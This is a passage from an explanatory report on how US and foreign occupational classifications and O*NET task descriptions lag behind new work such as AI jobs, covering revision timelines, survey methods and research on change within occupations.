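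Even after a complete changeover, an occupation may not get a separate figure. In May 2017 the bureau replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader groups because coders could not use employers' answers to distinguish similar occupations. It still combines some occupations under the 2018 list for the same reason. Before 2004 the survey also did not publish estimates for the residual "All Other" occupations, which would include new kinds of work without their own code.

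### Other countries' lists

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). According to the UN Statistics Division, countries use it to report comparable data, to model their own lists, or to classify jobs directly if they have no list. The last two editions date from 1988 and 2008, a 20-year gap like the one between the 1980 and 2000 US lists.

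The formal work on the 2008 edition was fairly quick, and as in the United States, the longer wait came before it began. In 2003, an international conference of labor statisticians called for an update and asked the ILO to finish it by late 2007, in time for the 2010 round of national censuses (ILO 2008). Experts adopted the list by resolution on December 6, 2007 (ILO 2007).

The next edition has taken longer to get under way. UN guidance recommends that the body responsible for a major classification consider the case for revision at least every five years, and the ILO presented such a case in October 2013. The issues it has collected for the revision include new occupations in information technology, e-commerce and social media. In a presentation to a UN committee, ILO (2022) gave the 22nd conference of labor statisticians as the target for a revised list. These conferences normally meet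 every five years and the 21st was in 2023, so the 22nd would probably be in 2028. The gap between editions would then again be twenty years, with fifteen of them coming after the first formal discussion. Countries would need more time after that to adapt the list and use it in their own surveys.

The United Kingdom issued editions of its Standard Occupational Classification in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. If that ten-year pattern holds, work that appeared in 2023 would wait until 2030 just for the next edition.

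Australia revised its list of occupations slowly until recently. From 2006 it shared a classification, ANZSCO, with New Zealand. In December 2024 it replaced ANZSCO with the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA), which the Australian Treasury (2024) called the first major update since 2006. The government had announced A$23.7 million for the update. New Zealand moved to its own list, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *OSCA* (2024). OSCA added more than 300 occupations and removed almost 250. It also lists the main tasks of every occupation. In the United States, only the separate O\*NET database does this in comparable detail.

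Under a new timetable, Australia plans to update its occupational classification in March 2027, March 2029 and March 2030, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *OSCA 2027* (2026). The 2027 and 2029 versions are each due a year after the call for submissions. The bureau's *Consultation draft* (2026) for the 2027 version proposes adding 30 occupations, including Artificial Intelligence Engineer (code 273334), and retiring existing occupations that have become too small. If the bureau keeps the proposal, Australia will have a code for AI engineers a little over four years after the release of ChatGPT.

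China moves faster still. Its Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security publishes a dictionary of occupations, most recently in 2022, and adds occupations in batches between editions. China Daily's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026) reports that the ministry has added 110 occupations in seven batches since 2019. More than 20 of the 72 occupations recognized over the previous five years involved AI. In July 2026 the ministry proposed 12 more for public consultation, along with specialties within existing occupations, such as AI agent developer. On September 9 it approved 11 new occupations and 23 specialties. According to China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions* (2026), the new occupations include digital twin engineers, who build virtual models of physical systems, and operators of robots controlled by AI. The ministry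 also revised six existing entries in that update, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026).

Employers and individuals can also propose new occupations. A 2025 notice from Shanghai's labor bureau, *关于开展新职业征集工作的通知*, invites suggestions for skilled occupations missing from the 2022 dictionary. District offices and industry departments forward the suggestions, and experts assess them. The bureau then consults the ministry and the public before anyone writes a training standard. The bureau accepts suggestions continuously, whereas the US committee takes formal proposals in two short comment periods per decade.

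### Did faster codes bring faster data?

China's batches show that a government can recognize new work within months of proposing it, but not that it can count the workers that quickly. A Chinese code mainly serves training and employment policy. Once the ministry recognizes an occupation, workers in it become eligible for certain support, and the ministry writes national standards for teaching and assessing them. Shanghai's 2026 list of subsidized training, *关于发布《上海市职业技能提升补贴目录（2026 年）》的通知* (2026), includes the AI trainer under the code 4-04-05-05. A worker like Ruth, who evaluates a language model's letters, might therefore find a relevant qualification in Shanghai more easily than statistics on her kind of work in the United States.

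The September announcement, as China Daily reported it, put the number of digital occupations at 113 but gave no worker count for any of them. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, add that China's classification has no task statements and that the country largely lacks the tools American researchers use to follow labor demand. China can add occupations quickly partly because its codes serve a different purpose. A ministry that wants to set a training standard does not have to consider, as the US committee must, whether surveys can measure an occupation or whether a new code would interrupt a statistical series.

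Australia is a better test, because its statistical office controls both the list and the main surveys. According to *OSCA 2024* (2026), the Australian Bureau of Statistics planned to release 2021 census results under the new codes in September 2026 and to start using the codes in its labor force survey that month. That is 21 months after the list came out, compared with more than four years for data scientists in the US employer survey. Results from the 2026 census are due in October 2027, and a survey of earnings will follow in January 2028.

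The bureau saves time by recoding answers it already holds. It can match the job descriptions people gave in the 2021 census to a list of occupations it wrote three years later. It also planned to recalculate its labor force series back to August 2006 using the new list, which would give users twenty years of comparable figures. A new code would then come with past figures, so the bureau could revise its categories faster without losing continuity. The quality of those past figures depends on how much detail people gave at the time, because recoding can't add what they left out.

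The change has still caused some disruption. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that analyzes the labor market, began moving its *Occupation and Industry Profiles* to the new list with figures from the 2021 census, so the first profiles based on the new codes describe the workforce of the year before ChatGPT's release. The agency stopped updating its data on the old list after February 2026, while the statistics bureau changed its survey methods and suspended some results. In *Strong growth in care, education and professional roles* (2026), the agency said it expected to resume its adjusted labor force series in November 2026, which left users without current occupation figures from it on either list for most of a year.

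Updating occupational codes faster has helped only where an agency also changed how it produces data. The United States could adopt the Australian method most easily in its household surveys, by recoding respondents' stored answers when a new list of occupations comes out, although the samples would still be too small to measure occupations with few workers. How well the employer survey could be recoded would depend on how much detail employers originally gave.

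### When would work created by AI appear?

Suppose that a distinct occupation began in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Adding the shortest, median and longest lags in the first table gives these dates for its first official US figure:

- 2023 + 14 = 2037
- 2023 + 20 = 2043
- 2023 + 33 = 2056

New codes arrive only with a new list, so the official calendar gives more useful dates than this simple sum, which treats the lag as if it could end in any year. The next table gives the dates if OMB keeps its ten-year cycle and the employer survey repeats its last changeover. Coding with the new list would start in November of the list's year, and the first clean estimate would come out in the spring three and a half years later.

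| First list to include the occupation | First clean employer figure | Lag from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Spring 2032 | 9 years |
| 2038 | Spring 2042 | 19 years |
| 2048 | Spring 2052 | 29 years |

If AI work got a code on the 2028 list, its lag would be shorter than that of any of the five computing occupations. The closest precedent is web development, which was about five years old when OMB issued the 1998 list, roughly the age AI work would be in 2028. Web development did not get a code on that list, and none of the seven computer codes on the household-survey list of January 2003 was for web work. OMB added web developers at its next revision. If AI work followed the same path, it would be added in 2038 and have its first employer figure in 2042, close to the date that the median lag gives.

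The wait may be shorter this time. Recognition took about 29, 15 and 8 years in the three SOC cases, so the wait roughly halved each time. Another halving would bring recognition in 2027, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects OMB to announce the final 2028 list. However, three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the committee would have to settle on the occupation before the list is final. AI has also had far more public attention than the Web had in 1998, which makes it more likely that someone submitted a well-documented proposal in 2024.

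The main obstacle is that many AI job titles do not yet have a stable meaning. According to the Federal Register notice for 2018, the SOC includes a file of titles that each belong to exactly one occupation, and the standing committee can add to it between revisions. A title such as "AI specialist", which could describe a programmer, a trainer or a salesperson, would not qualify. Some of the work may also change or disappear before 2038, and so never get its own code. AI engineers have a better chance than most, because their work resembles existing engineering jobs and Australia has already drafted a definition.

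Household surveys could shorten the wait. If the American Community Survey adopts the 2028 list as quickly as it adopted the 2018 one, it could publish a figure for a new occupation in 2029, six years after the assumed start. The occupation would have to be on the 2028 list and be large enough to keep its own line in the Census Bureau's condensed version.

Recoding old answers could recover some of the missing years when a code comes late. Australia plans to publish its 2026 census results using the 2024 list, which has no code for AI engineers, and then recode them to later versions as soon as practicable. If the 2027 list includes AI engineers, the bureau could count the people who described that job in 2026. A US agency that kept respondents' answers from 2023 onward could do the same after 2028 or 2038.

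## How are the official descriptions of tasks kept up to date?

At least half of the occupations in O\*NET still have task ratings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Labor Department updates the ratings by surveying workers and experts, usually covering about 100 of the more than 900 occupations each year. In August 2026 it published new ratings for 205. Some work changes slowly, so an old rating can still be accurate. Even a new rating can miss changes that have reached only a few employers.

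### From the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to O\*NET

The department's earlier catalogue, the DOT, was originally made for public employment offices to match job seekers with vacancies. The first edition came out in 1939, followed by new editions in 1949, 1965 and 1977 and a last revision in 1991. The gaps were 10 to 16 years, although the department issued some supplements in between.

Government analysts wrote the entries. They visited workplaces, watched people work, interviewed workers and supervisors, and then defined each job and rated its demands. The 1977 edition drew on about 75,000 of these on-site studies. Analysts can notice things that workers would not think to report, but the method is slow, and the results depend on which workplaces the analysts choose.

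In 1980 the National Research Council published a critical review of the DOT. It found that the analysts had concentrated on factories instead of drawing a representative sample of workplaces, so the DOT described manufacturing jobs in great detail and office and service jobs in much less detail. Some entries had little supporting documentation, and the ratings appeared to understate the demands of jobs held mainly by women.

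According to *A Database for a Changing Economy*, the National Research Council's 2010 review of O\*NET, both the 1980 reviewers and a 1993 advisory panel also thought that collecting data on more than 12,000 titles cost too much and took too long. Both recommended merging the titles into fewer, broader occupations. The first O\*NET database, released in 1998, had 1,122 occupations, which the department later realigned with the SOC.

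Broader occupational categories cost less to describe but hide differences between jobs. The 2010 review found that human resource managers wanted narrower categories, while state labor market analysts wanted O\*NET to stay close to the SOC so they could attach wage and employment data to each description. The panel did not agree on how finely O\*NET should divide occupations, but it warned that an average across very different jobs may mislead.

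O\*NET can describe a new kind of work before the SOC has a code for it. By 2009 the department had added 153 "new and emerging" occupations, most of them subdivisions of SOC categories. Ten of the new codes in the 2010 SOC matched or resembled occupations that O\*NET already had. The SOC committee rejected many more of the department's suggestions because it judged that federal surveys could not measure them.

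### How O\*NET rates tasks

RTI International, a research contractor, has surveyed workers for O\*NET continuously since June 2001. The survey plan that O\*NET submitted to OMB for 2024 to 2027 has these main steps:

1. Staff put 30 to 50 occupations from similar industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, into one group.
2. They draw a sample of workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, favoring industries where those occupations are common.
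3. A caller asks a contact at each workplace about up to ten occupations and stops after finding five. The contact lists the employees in them, and a computer picks up to 20 at random, with no more than eight from one occupation.
4. Each chosen worker receives $10 and a questionnaire that takes about half an hour. It includes a list of tasks for the occupation. The worker marks the relevant ones, rates how often they come up and how important they are, and can write in tasks that the list leaves out.
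5. Staff check the answers, weight them to represent the occupation and publish the averages.

Staff compile the first task list for an occupation from material on the internet. They revise it at each update, using new information and any relevant tasks that workers wrote in. The questionnaire has three versions, which cover knowledge, work activities and working conditions, and O\*NET requires at least 15 valid responses to each. All three contain the same task list, so the task ratings normally come from at least 45 people.

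The sample can leave out industries where an occupation is rare, as long as the remaining ones employ at least half of its workers. O\*NET tested this rule on 18 occupations and found no systematic difference between results at 50 percent coverage and at 80 percent. The test is reassuring about stable work, but it is weaker evidence that the rule works when a technology first changes an occupation in an unusual industry.

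For occupations that are small, new or hard to find, O\*NET surveys experts instead. An expert needs five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, including at least one year in the occupation, and must have been active in it within the past six months. Staff usually find experts through professional associations and aim for 20 completed questionnaires per occupation.

O\*NET increasingly depends on these experts because fewer employers and workers respond. From 2020 to 2022, 39 percent of eligible workplaces took part, and 48 percent of the workers chosen there returned a questionnaire, for a combined rate of about 19 percent. The averages since 2001 were 68 and 63 percent, or about 43 percent combined. O\*NET (2024) therefore planned to use experts for 60 of every 100 occupations it updates, up from 25 in earlier years.

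Experts may know more than the average worker about where an occupation is heading. But they are not a random sample, and O\*NET does not weight their answers. If O\*NET moves an occupation from the worker survey to the expert survey, its ratings could change because the work changed or because different people answered.

The checks in the last step remove about a tenth of returned questionnaires. Staff look closely at people who say the description does not fit their job at all and who rate fewer than a third of the tasks as important, and they also review statistical outliers. These checks can catch an office manager who fills in the form for a surgeon, but they could also exclude a worker whose job has changed earlier than everyone else's. An analyst makes the final decision in each case, so whether that worker's answers are kept depends on whether the analyst recognizes early change.

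O\*NET also publishes "emerging tasks", which are additions to an occupation's established list. In the August 2026 release, it added or updated them for 49 occupations. For an earlier release, O\*NET used AI together with experts to identify new tasks involving drones in 55 occupations at once, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. This is faster than waiting for each occupation's turn in the survey, and O\*NET could use the same method to look for tasks such as checking a language model's drafts.

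### How old the ratings are

O\*NET prioritizes occupations with old data, fast growth or recent changes in the SOC. At 100 occupations a year, updating all of them takes about nine years. Researchers can therefore use the program's release history to work out how many ratings must be old.

O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists the number of occupations in each update from 2003 to August 2024. The 2023 update covered 90. The 2024 update covered 101, but 21 of those received only new ability and skill ratings, so at most 80 received new task ratings. The main 2025 release had new task ratings for 78 occupations, and the August 2026 release had them for 205. Together, these four releases updated task ratings for at most 453 occupations.

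According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), 912 occupations now have data from workers or experts. At least 459 of them must therefore have task ratings that came out in August 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT. The same subtraction gives minimums for earlier dates:

| Latest task ratings came out in or before | Minimum number of occupations | Share of the 912 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 459 | 50% |
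| August 2021 | 379 | 42% |
| August 2020 | 279 | 31% |
| August 2019 | 179 | 20% |
| August 2018 | 79 | 9% |

The true numbers are higher if any occupation came up twice in the period. The answers are also older than the release dates, because staff need time to collect and process them. The table counts every occupation equally, so the share of workers in occupations with old ratings could be larger or smaller than these percentages. O\*NET publishes the collection date with the data, so researchers can check how old the data are for any single occupation.

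The latest release is an improvement. If O\*NET could update 205 occupations every year, updating all of them would take about four and a half years. But it planned to update only 50 to 100 in each annual release through 2027, depending on funding and response rates. It estimated the cost of data collection at about $9.7 million a year.

Even frequent updates would not make O\*NET a good record of change. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point out that its designers did not intend it for comparisons over time. New averages replace the old ones, so researchers tracking an occupation have to use earlier releases, where the task list, the sample and the type of respondent may all differ.

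### Old descriptions and wrong descriptions

The date of a rating shows when somebody last checked it, but the work may or may not have changed since. Brookings notes that some training programs for car mechanics still teach carburetors, which new cars have not had for 30 years, and neglect computer-based diagnosis. Those courses are out of date, but O\*NET's task list for the occupation is current.

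The official description of electricians lags behind the work some electricians do. Base Power, a Texas company that installs home batteries, advertises for a "journeyman electrician", a traditional title, but its electricians need to understand systems in which power flows from the grid to the house and back. O\*NET's task list does not fully capture this work because it describes a typical electrician. A new survey would not necessarily correct that, since most electricians may still not install batteries.

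The same difficulty would arise with AI. If a fifth of lawyers handed most of their drafting to a language model and lowered their rating of its importance from 4.5 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, the average for all lawyers would fall by only 0.4. O\*NET's typical margin of error on a five-point question with 15 to 25 respondents is 0.6 in either direction. Task ratings have about three times as many respondents, which would reduce the margin to about 0.35. But comparing two surveys combines the errors of both, which raises the margin to about 0.5, so a fall of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

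The lawyers might not lower their ratings at all, because a lawyer who checks a model's draft is still responsible for the contract and may keep rating contract preparation as frequent and very important. The task questionnaire has questions about relevance, frequency and importance, but none about whether a person or a machine does the work. A task's rating can therefore stay the same after the task moves to a machine, even in a survey from this year.

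Asking who or what performs each task would help more with this problem than asking the present questions faster. Faster surveys would help more where AI creates tasks missing from the list, because workers could then write them in. Some old descriptions need neither a new question nor a faster survey.

### Disability claims and the 1991 catalogue

The DOT was last updated in 1991, but the Social Security Administration still uses it to decide disability claims. The agency denies benefits to applicants who cannot do their old jobs if it decides they could do another kind of work that exists in large numbers. Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* gives the example of microfilm processor, a job few people still do. The agency could reject a claim because the DOT lists that job.

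The catalogue also omits technology jobs that have appeared since the 1990s, and it has little detail on the mental demands of work, which matter in claims based on mental illness. Obsolete entries can lead to wrongful denials, and missing entries could favor applicants by leaving out work they could do.

O\*NET was not a suitable replacement. A representative of the agency told the National Research Council that O\*NET's occupations were too broad and that it lacked detailed information on physical abilities. Merging titles had made O\*NET affordable but less useful for disability claims. In 2012 the agency began work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics on a new source, the Occupational Requirements Survey. By late 2025 the agency had spent more than $300 million on the project, or roughly $23 million a year, more than twice the annual cost of O\*NET's data collection.

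The agency had expected to switch to the new data in 2020. In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the agency had neither a clear plan nor a target date for the switch. The survey was already producing data, but the agency still needed new rules and computer systems. It had put the computer work on hold until the rules were ready.

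In November 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule that would have introduced the new data. The rule would also have changed how the agency considers age, and critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose benefits. Michelle Spadafore, a disability lawyer in New York, said that stopping the rule was worth a delay in updating the job data. Frank Bisignano, the Social Security commissioner, said he hoped for an update but gave no timeline. Data collection has continued, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) planned another three years of it from 2026.

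The agency has made one smaller correction. In 2024 it identified 114 DOT occupations that barely exist or have disappeared, including telegraphers, and said it would stop using them as grounds for denying a claim. This was much simpler than replacing the catalogue, and it removed some of the worst errors. But the 114 are less than 1 percent of the titles, and removing them doesn't add new jobs or correct the remaining descriptions.

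Federal regulations still cite the DOT 23 times, according to O\*NET, including in rules on immigration, civil rights and labor standards. Once legal decisions depend on a catalogue, an agency may be unable to use better data it has produced, because changing the descriptions also changes who qualifies under the rules. O\*NET could have the same problem if its categories are written into the rules of more programs.

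### Updating the descriptions with AI

In June 2026 the Labor Department asked the public how to modernize O\*NET and CareerOneStop, its website for job seekers. The department's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026) lists timeliness, finer detail and easier links with other systems as areas for improvement. According to Brookings, the department also wanted ideas on how AI could help revise tasks and skills faster. It accepted comments until August 10 and said they might inform its planning and later purchases, but it did not commit to any change.

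The National Career Development Association (2026), the main US association for career development, was among those that replied. A coalition led by 1EdTech, an education technology group, wanted the department to maintain authoritative data and adopt existing open standards instead of building another platform for the public. Open standards would make the data easier to share but would not by themselves update the task ratings.

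O\*NET already uses AI for other parts of its database. In December 2025 it used AI and experts to update its ratings of work styles, meaning personal traits that matter in a job, for 891 occupations. In February 2026 it used machine learning and experts to update vocational interests for 871. Each update covered nearly every occupation at once. O\*NET also takes software skills and job titles from employers' advertisements. Task ratings still depend on questionnaires, so one occupation's page can combine a list of software from this year with task ratings from 2019.

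The program may soon make further use of those ratings. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) recommend 16 measures of AI's effect on work for the database, including four on the performance of tasks. Of the 19 main studies they reviewed, 16 already used O\*NET data, so errors in the task lists can carry over into many exposure scores.

AI would probably be most useful for drafting task lists. A model can search recent job descriptions and propose missing tasks for experts to accept or reject, much as O\*NET did with drones. Rating the frequency and importance of tasks is harder, because the ratings depend on what people do at work. A language model has learned from older descriptions of occupations, probably including O\*NET's own pages, and could repeat an outdated rating without any sign of the error.

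The department could test this before relying on it. Before publishing the next annual update, due in mid-2027, O\*NET could have a model rate the same tasks without seeing the new answers, then compare the two sets of ratings. The most informative cases would be occupations whose ratings had changed since the previous survey, because a model that copied the old ratings would do well on the others.

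## How much change did past categories miss?

For most features of work that US studies have tracked over time, at least half of the change happened within occupations that kept their codes. Counts of workers by occupation miss that change. Researchers have measured some of it using old job advertisements, surveys of workers and official indexes of job titles. The estimates from job titles vary widely, partly because they depend on when and how thoroughly an agency updated its index.

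### Splitting the change in two

The average task content of work can change because employment moves between occupations, or because people in the same occupation start to do different things. Economists separate these effects with a shift-share decomposition. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, use this version:

ΔT = Σ(s₀ × Δx) + Σ(x₀ × Δs) + Σ(Δs × Δx)

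T is the average amount of a task across all workers, such as the share of their time that they spend writing letters. Each occupation has a share of employment, s, and an average amount of the task, x. The subscript 0 marks the first year, Δ means the change since then, and Σ means a sum over all occupations. The formula has three parts:

- The within-occupation part, Σ(s₀ × Δx), is the change that would have happened if every occupation had kept its share of employment.
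- The between-occupation part, Σ(x₀ × Δs), is the change that would have happened if the work inside each occupation had stayed the same.
- The interaction, Σ(Δs × Δx), arises when an occupation's size and its tasks change together. In practice it is usually small.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees in two occupations and buys software that drafts letters.

| | Employees before | Employees after | Time spent writing before | Time spent writing after |
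|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence clerks | 600 | 400 | 50% | 30% |
| Claims adjusters | 400 | 600 | 20% | 10% |
| All staff | 1,000 | 1,000 | 38% | 18% |

Writing falls from 38 to 18 percent of working time, a drop of 20 percentage points. The formula divides it as follows:

- Within occupations: 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−10) = −16 points
- Between occupations: 50 × (−0.2) + 20 × 0.2 = −6 points
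- Interaction: (−0.2) × (−20) + 0.2 × (−10) = +2 points

An analyst who has official counts for both years but only the old task descriptions can calculate just the between-occupation part of the change. That part is a fall of 6 points, less than a third of the real fall. Using only the new descriptions for both years would give a fall of 4 points. To measure the whole change, she needs the descriptions from both years.

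The split between within-occupation and between-occupation change also depends on how finely the list divides work. If the statistical agency merged clerks and adjusters into one occupation, the whole fall would count as within-occupation change. Studies that use different lists can therefore divide the same change differently.

### Advertisements and surveys of workers

Newspaper job ads are one of the few sources that describe the same jobs over many decades. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2020) used more than eight million of them in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary, the ads came from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and the researchers used a model to match each one to a job title and an SOC code. They then measured how often the ads contained words for different kinds of task,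 such as routine manual work or non-routine analysis.

In job ads, words for routine manual tasks became rarer, while words for analysis and for dealing with people became more common. Atalay and colleagues report in *The changing nature of work in the US* that most of this change occurred within occupations. Ads for managers, for example, increasingly asked for analytic and interactive work and mentioned routine tasks less, although the job title stayed the same. An earlier version of the study, *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (2017), shows that from 1960 to 2000, shifts within occupations were at least as important to the decline of routine tasks as shifts between them.

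A more detailed occupation list would still have missed some of this change. According to the 2020 article, a substantial fraction of the total change happened within narrowly defined job titles, which divide work more finely than any SOC code.

Advertisements are limited evidence because they describe what employers wanted, which may differ from what the people they hired did. Employers may also have started to mention analysis because it sounded attractive. The sample also contains too many ads for sales, health and engineering jobs and too few for production, transport and repair work. The researchers checked for such problems, but three newspapers from Boston and New York cannot fully represent the country.

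West Germany repeatedly surveyed workers about their own jobs, and Alexandra Spitz-Oener used the answers in a 2006 article on change within occupations. She found that occupations required more complex skills in the late 1990s than in 1979, especially where computers had spread fastest. A study by Martina Bisello and others, cited by Freeman and colleagues, tracked eight features of work in 15 European countries between 1995 and 2015. For seven of the eight features, change within occupations made up the larger part of the total.

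The United States has no comparable series of worker surveys, so Freeman and colleagues built one from old O\*NET releases. They compared periods centered on 2005 and 2015, using workers' answers but not experts'. Their 371 occupations covered about 60 percent of employment. For 222 of 244 questions, the change within occupations was larger than the change between them. The average importance of computer knowledge, for instance, rose by 0.241 on a five-point scale, and 0.235 of that came from within occupations.

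Employment counts alone would sometimes have given the wrong direction of change. For example, the share of workers who spent much of their time on repetitive motions rose by 0.8 percentage points. Employment shifted away from repetitive occupations, which by itself would have lowered the share by 0.6 points, but the work within occupations became more repetitive, which added 1.3 points.

The counts showed little of the change in work, partly because the mix of occupations barely moved. Only about 8 percent of workers would have had to switch occupations to turn the 2005 mix into the 2015 mix. An occupation's degree of automation in 2005 also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its share of employment changed. The newspaper ads covered forty years, which gave the mix more time to change. This may be why shifts between occupations matter more in that study.

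The O\*NET samples usually had only 20 to 40 workers per occupation. Random errors should largely cancel out across hundreds of occupations, but changes in how workers understood a question would not. The questions also concern general features of work, such as teamwork, so the results do not show which tasks changed.

### New titles under old codes

New work can be identified from job titles that appear in a later official index but not in an earlier one. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, an early version of an article published in 2011, Lin (2009) compared the 1965, 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), and the census indexes of 1990 and 2000. He used the agencies' documents to exclude titles they had only renamed or recoded. That left 830 new titles out of 12,741 in the 1991 DOT, and 840 out of 30,900 in the 2000 census index.

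The indexes do not show how many people hold each title, so Lin estimated the numbers from the share of each occupation's titles that were new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, he assigns 5 percent of its workers to new work. By his estimate, 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 had jobs that the DOT had not listed in 1965. The figure was 8.2 percent for 1990, measured against the 1977 DOT, and 4.4 percent for 2000, measured against the 1990 census index. Lin warns against reading the lower figures as a decline in new work, because the source of the titles changed.

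In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to census indexes from 1930 to 2018. They used software to match successive editions, then checked the results by hand. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" as new because "Software developer" was already in the index. They estimate that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

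A new title seldom means a new occupation code. When the Census Bureau added "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, it filed the title under "Computer scientists and systems analysts", so the published data showed only the broader category. The 60 percent figure also does not measure how much work changed. A new title can be a modest specialization of an old job, and tasks can change while the title stays the same, as they did for managers in Atalay's advertisements.

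The 60 percent figure is probably too high even as a count of people. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues matched job descriptions in confidential American Community Survey records to the closest titles in the index, and found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. Imputation puts that share at about one in three.

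Imputation overstates new work because it counts a new title as immediately having as many workers as an established one. The error was proportionally largest in sales, farming and mining, and transportation, and close to zero for technicians, while in health services the method understated new work. The direct count is cautious because the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work. If imputation overstated the 60 percent by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. The error is probably smaller for titles that have had since the 1940s or 1950s to gain workers, so the true share may be between a third and 60 percent.

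The direct count also shows differences between workers who share an occupational code. Workers in new job titles are younger and more educated than others in the same detailed occupation. They earn about 1.8 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, or 3.8 percent more if the new title is linked to technology. This premium, which may partly reflect which workers enter new jobs, is not visible in the occupation's average wage.

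### Why title counts depend on the index

Census managers add a title to the index when coders keep meeting an answer they cannot match and the managers then judge it distinct and common enough. People can be doing the work long before that. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves to the census as bicycle merchants in 1900 and aeroplane inventors in 1910. The index did not include "Airplane designer" until 1950, or "Sommelier" until 2010.

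Autor and colleagues also report that the bureau added few titles in 1990 and 2010, which they believe reflected its priorities at the time rather than a lack of new work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used data from the 2024 study to calculate the share of employment in each period's new titles. The table compares some of their figures with Lin's estimates and the direct count.

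| Employment in | New titles from | Source and method | Share in new titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1940s | Census index, imputed | 26.7% |
| 1950 | 1930–1950 | Census index, counted from people's answers | 7.2% |
| 1990 | 1977–1991 | DOT, imputed | 8.2% |
| 1990 | 1980s | Census index, imputed | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 1990s | Census index, imputed after screening with agency documents | 4.4% |
| 2000 | 1990s | Census index, imputed after software matching and manual checks | 11.4% |

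For 1990, the DOT shows more than twice as much new work as the census index. The DOT comparison covers a few more years, but much of the gap is probably due to the limited census update in 1990. If so, some new titles from the 1980s would have entered the index only in 2000, inflating that year's share of 11.4 percent. The imputed share for 1950 was inflated because the bureau had reorganized its index. The direct count for that year is barely a quarter as large, even though it covers two decades of new titles instead of one.

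The two estimates for 2000 differ by a factor of 2.6, even though both compare the census indexes of 1990 and 2000. How researchers decide which titles are new evidently affects the result as much as the update schedule does. Such estimates are therefore better for comparing occupations or cities at one date than for judging whether new work is appearing faster.

The census index is also no guide to work that disappears. The bureau does not systematically remove extinct titles, because they sometimes come back.

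### What harmonized codes can and cannot do

Researchers who want to track occupations over a long period usually use harmonized codes, which assign every year's data to one old or simplified list. The best-known version is the IPUMS conversion to the 1950 census categories, which now extends to 2023. IPUMS coded the original answers directly for its own samples from before 1940, but for most later years it converted codes the Census Bureau had already assigned. IPUMS also offers a simplified version of the 1990 list for data from 1950 onward.

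Cashiers show why such codes are useful. The 1950 list classed them as clerical workers, and the 2000 list put them in sales. A researcher who compares each year's major groups as published will find that clerical work shrank and sales work grew by the number of cashiers, although the job itself had not changed. This could easily look like an effect of office computers. The IPUMS code avoids the false shift by keeping cashiers in clerical work through 2023, but a loss of cashier jobs to self-checkout machines would now register as a decline in clerical work.

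Harmonizing to the 1950 list also hides occupations that developed later. That list had 287 occupations, while the 2000 census list had 543. Meyer and Osborne (2005) point out in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations* that the 1950-based code does not separate computer programmers from electrical engineers or mathematical scientists. A researcher could therefore use it to study the decline of farming but not the rise of programming. The code does keep eleven kinds of apprentice that later lists dropped.

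A category in a harmonized series can be empty even though people still do the work. The IPUMS code has no athletes after 1960, presumably because later census lists placed them in a broader group that IPUMS had to assign elsewhere. It also has no blacksmiths after 1970, but few were left by then.

To keep more of the newer occupations, Meyer and Osborne built a list of 389 categories for 1960 to 2000, mostly from the 1990 census list. They relied on Census Bureau tables showing how people coded under one list would be coded under the next. Some occupations carried over well. For example, 95 percent of the people in the 1970 category for programmers were still classified as programmers under the 1980 list. But the 1970 category for retail sales workers other than clerks split into seven, and only 37 percent of its members went into the largest, sellers of motor vehicles and boats. That label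 would have been wrong for most of the group, so Meyer and Osborne put the whole group in a general category for other salespeople.

Harmonized codes make the series consistent by using broader categories, so the decomposition counts more of the change as within-occupation change. The codes don't show what that change was. Meyer and Osborne note that nurses have had a consistently defined category for decades, while technology has greatly altered their duties. Harmonized codes can therefore correct the between-occupation part of the formula, but the within-occupation part still requires descriptions of the work from both dates.

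### How far the results carry over to AI

The general pattern probably applies to AI. AI affects tasks, and the mix of occupations changes slowly, so most of its early effect on tasks should appear within existing occupational codes.

The size of past changes is a poor basis for forecasting how much AI will change tasks, because generative AI is spreading through workplaces faster than computers did. Most of the changes that Freeman and colleagues measured between 2005 and 2015 were modest. By the second quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. Computers reached that level at work in 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market PCs, according to Esposito and Zhang. Fast adoption does not prove that tasks are changing equally fast, though.

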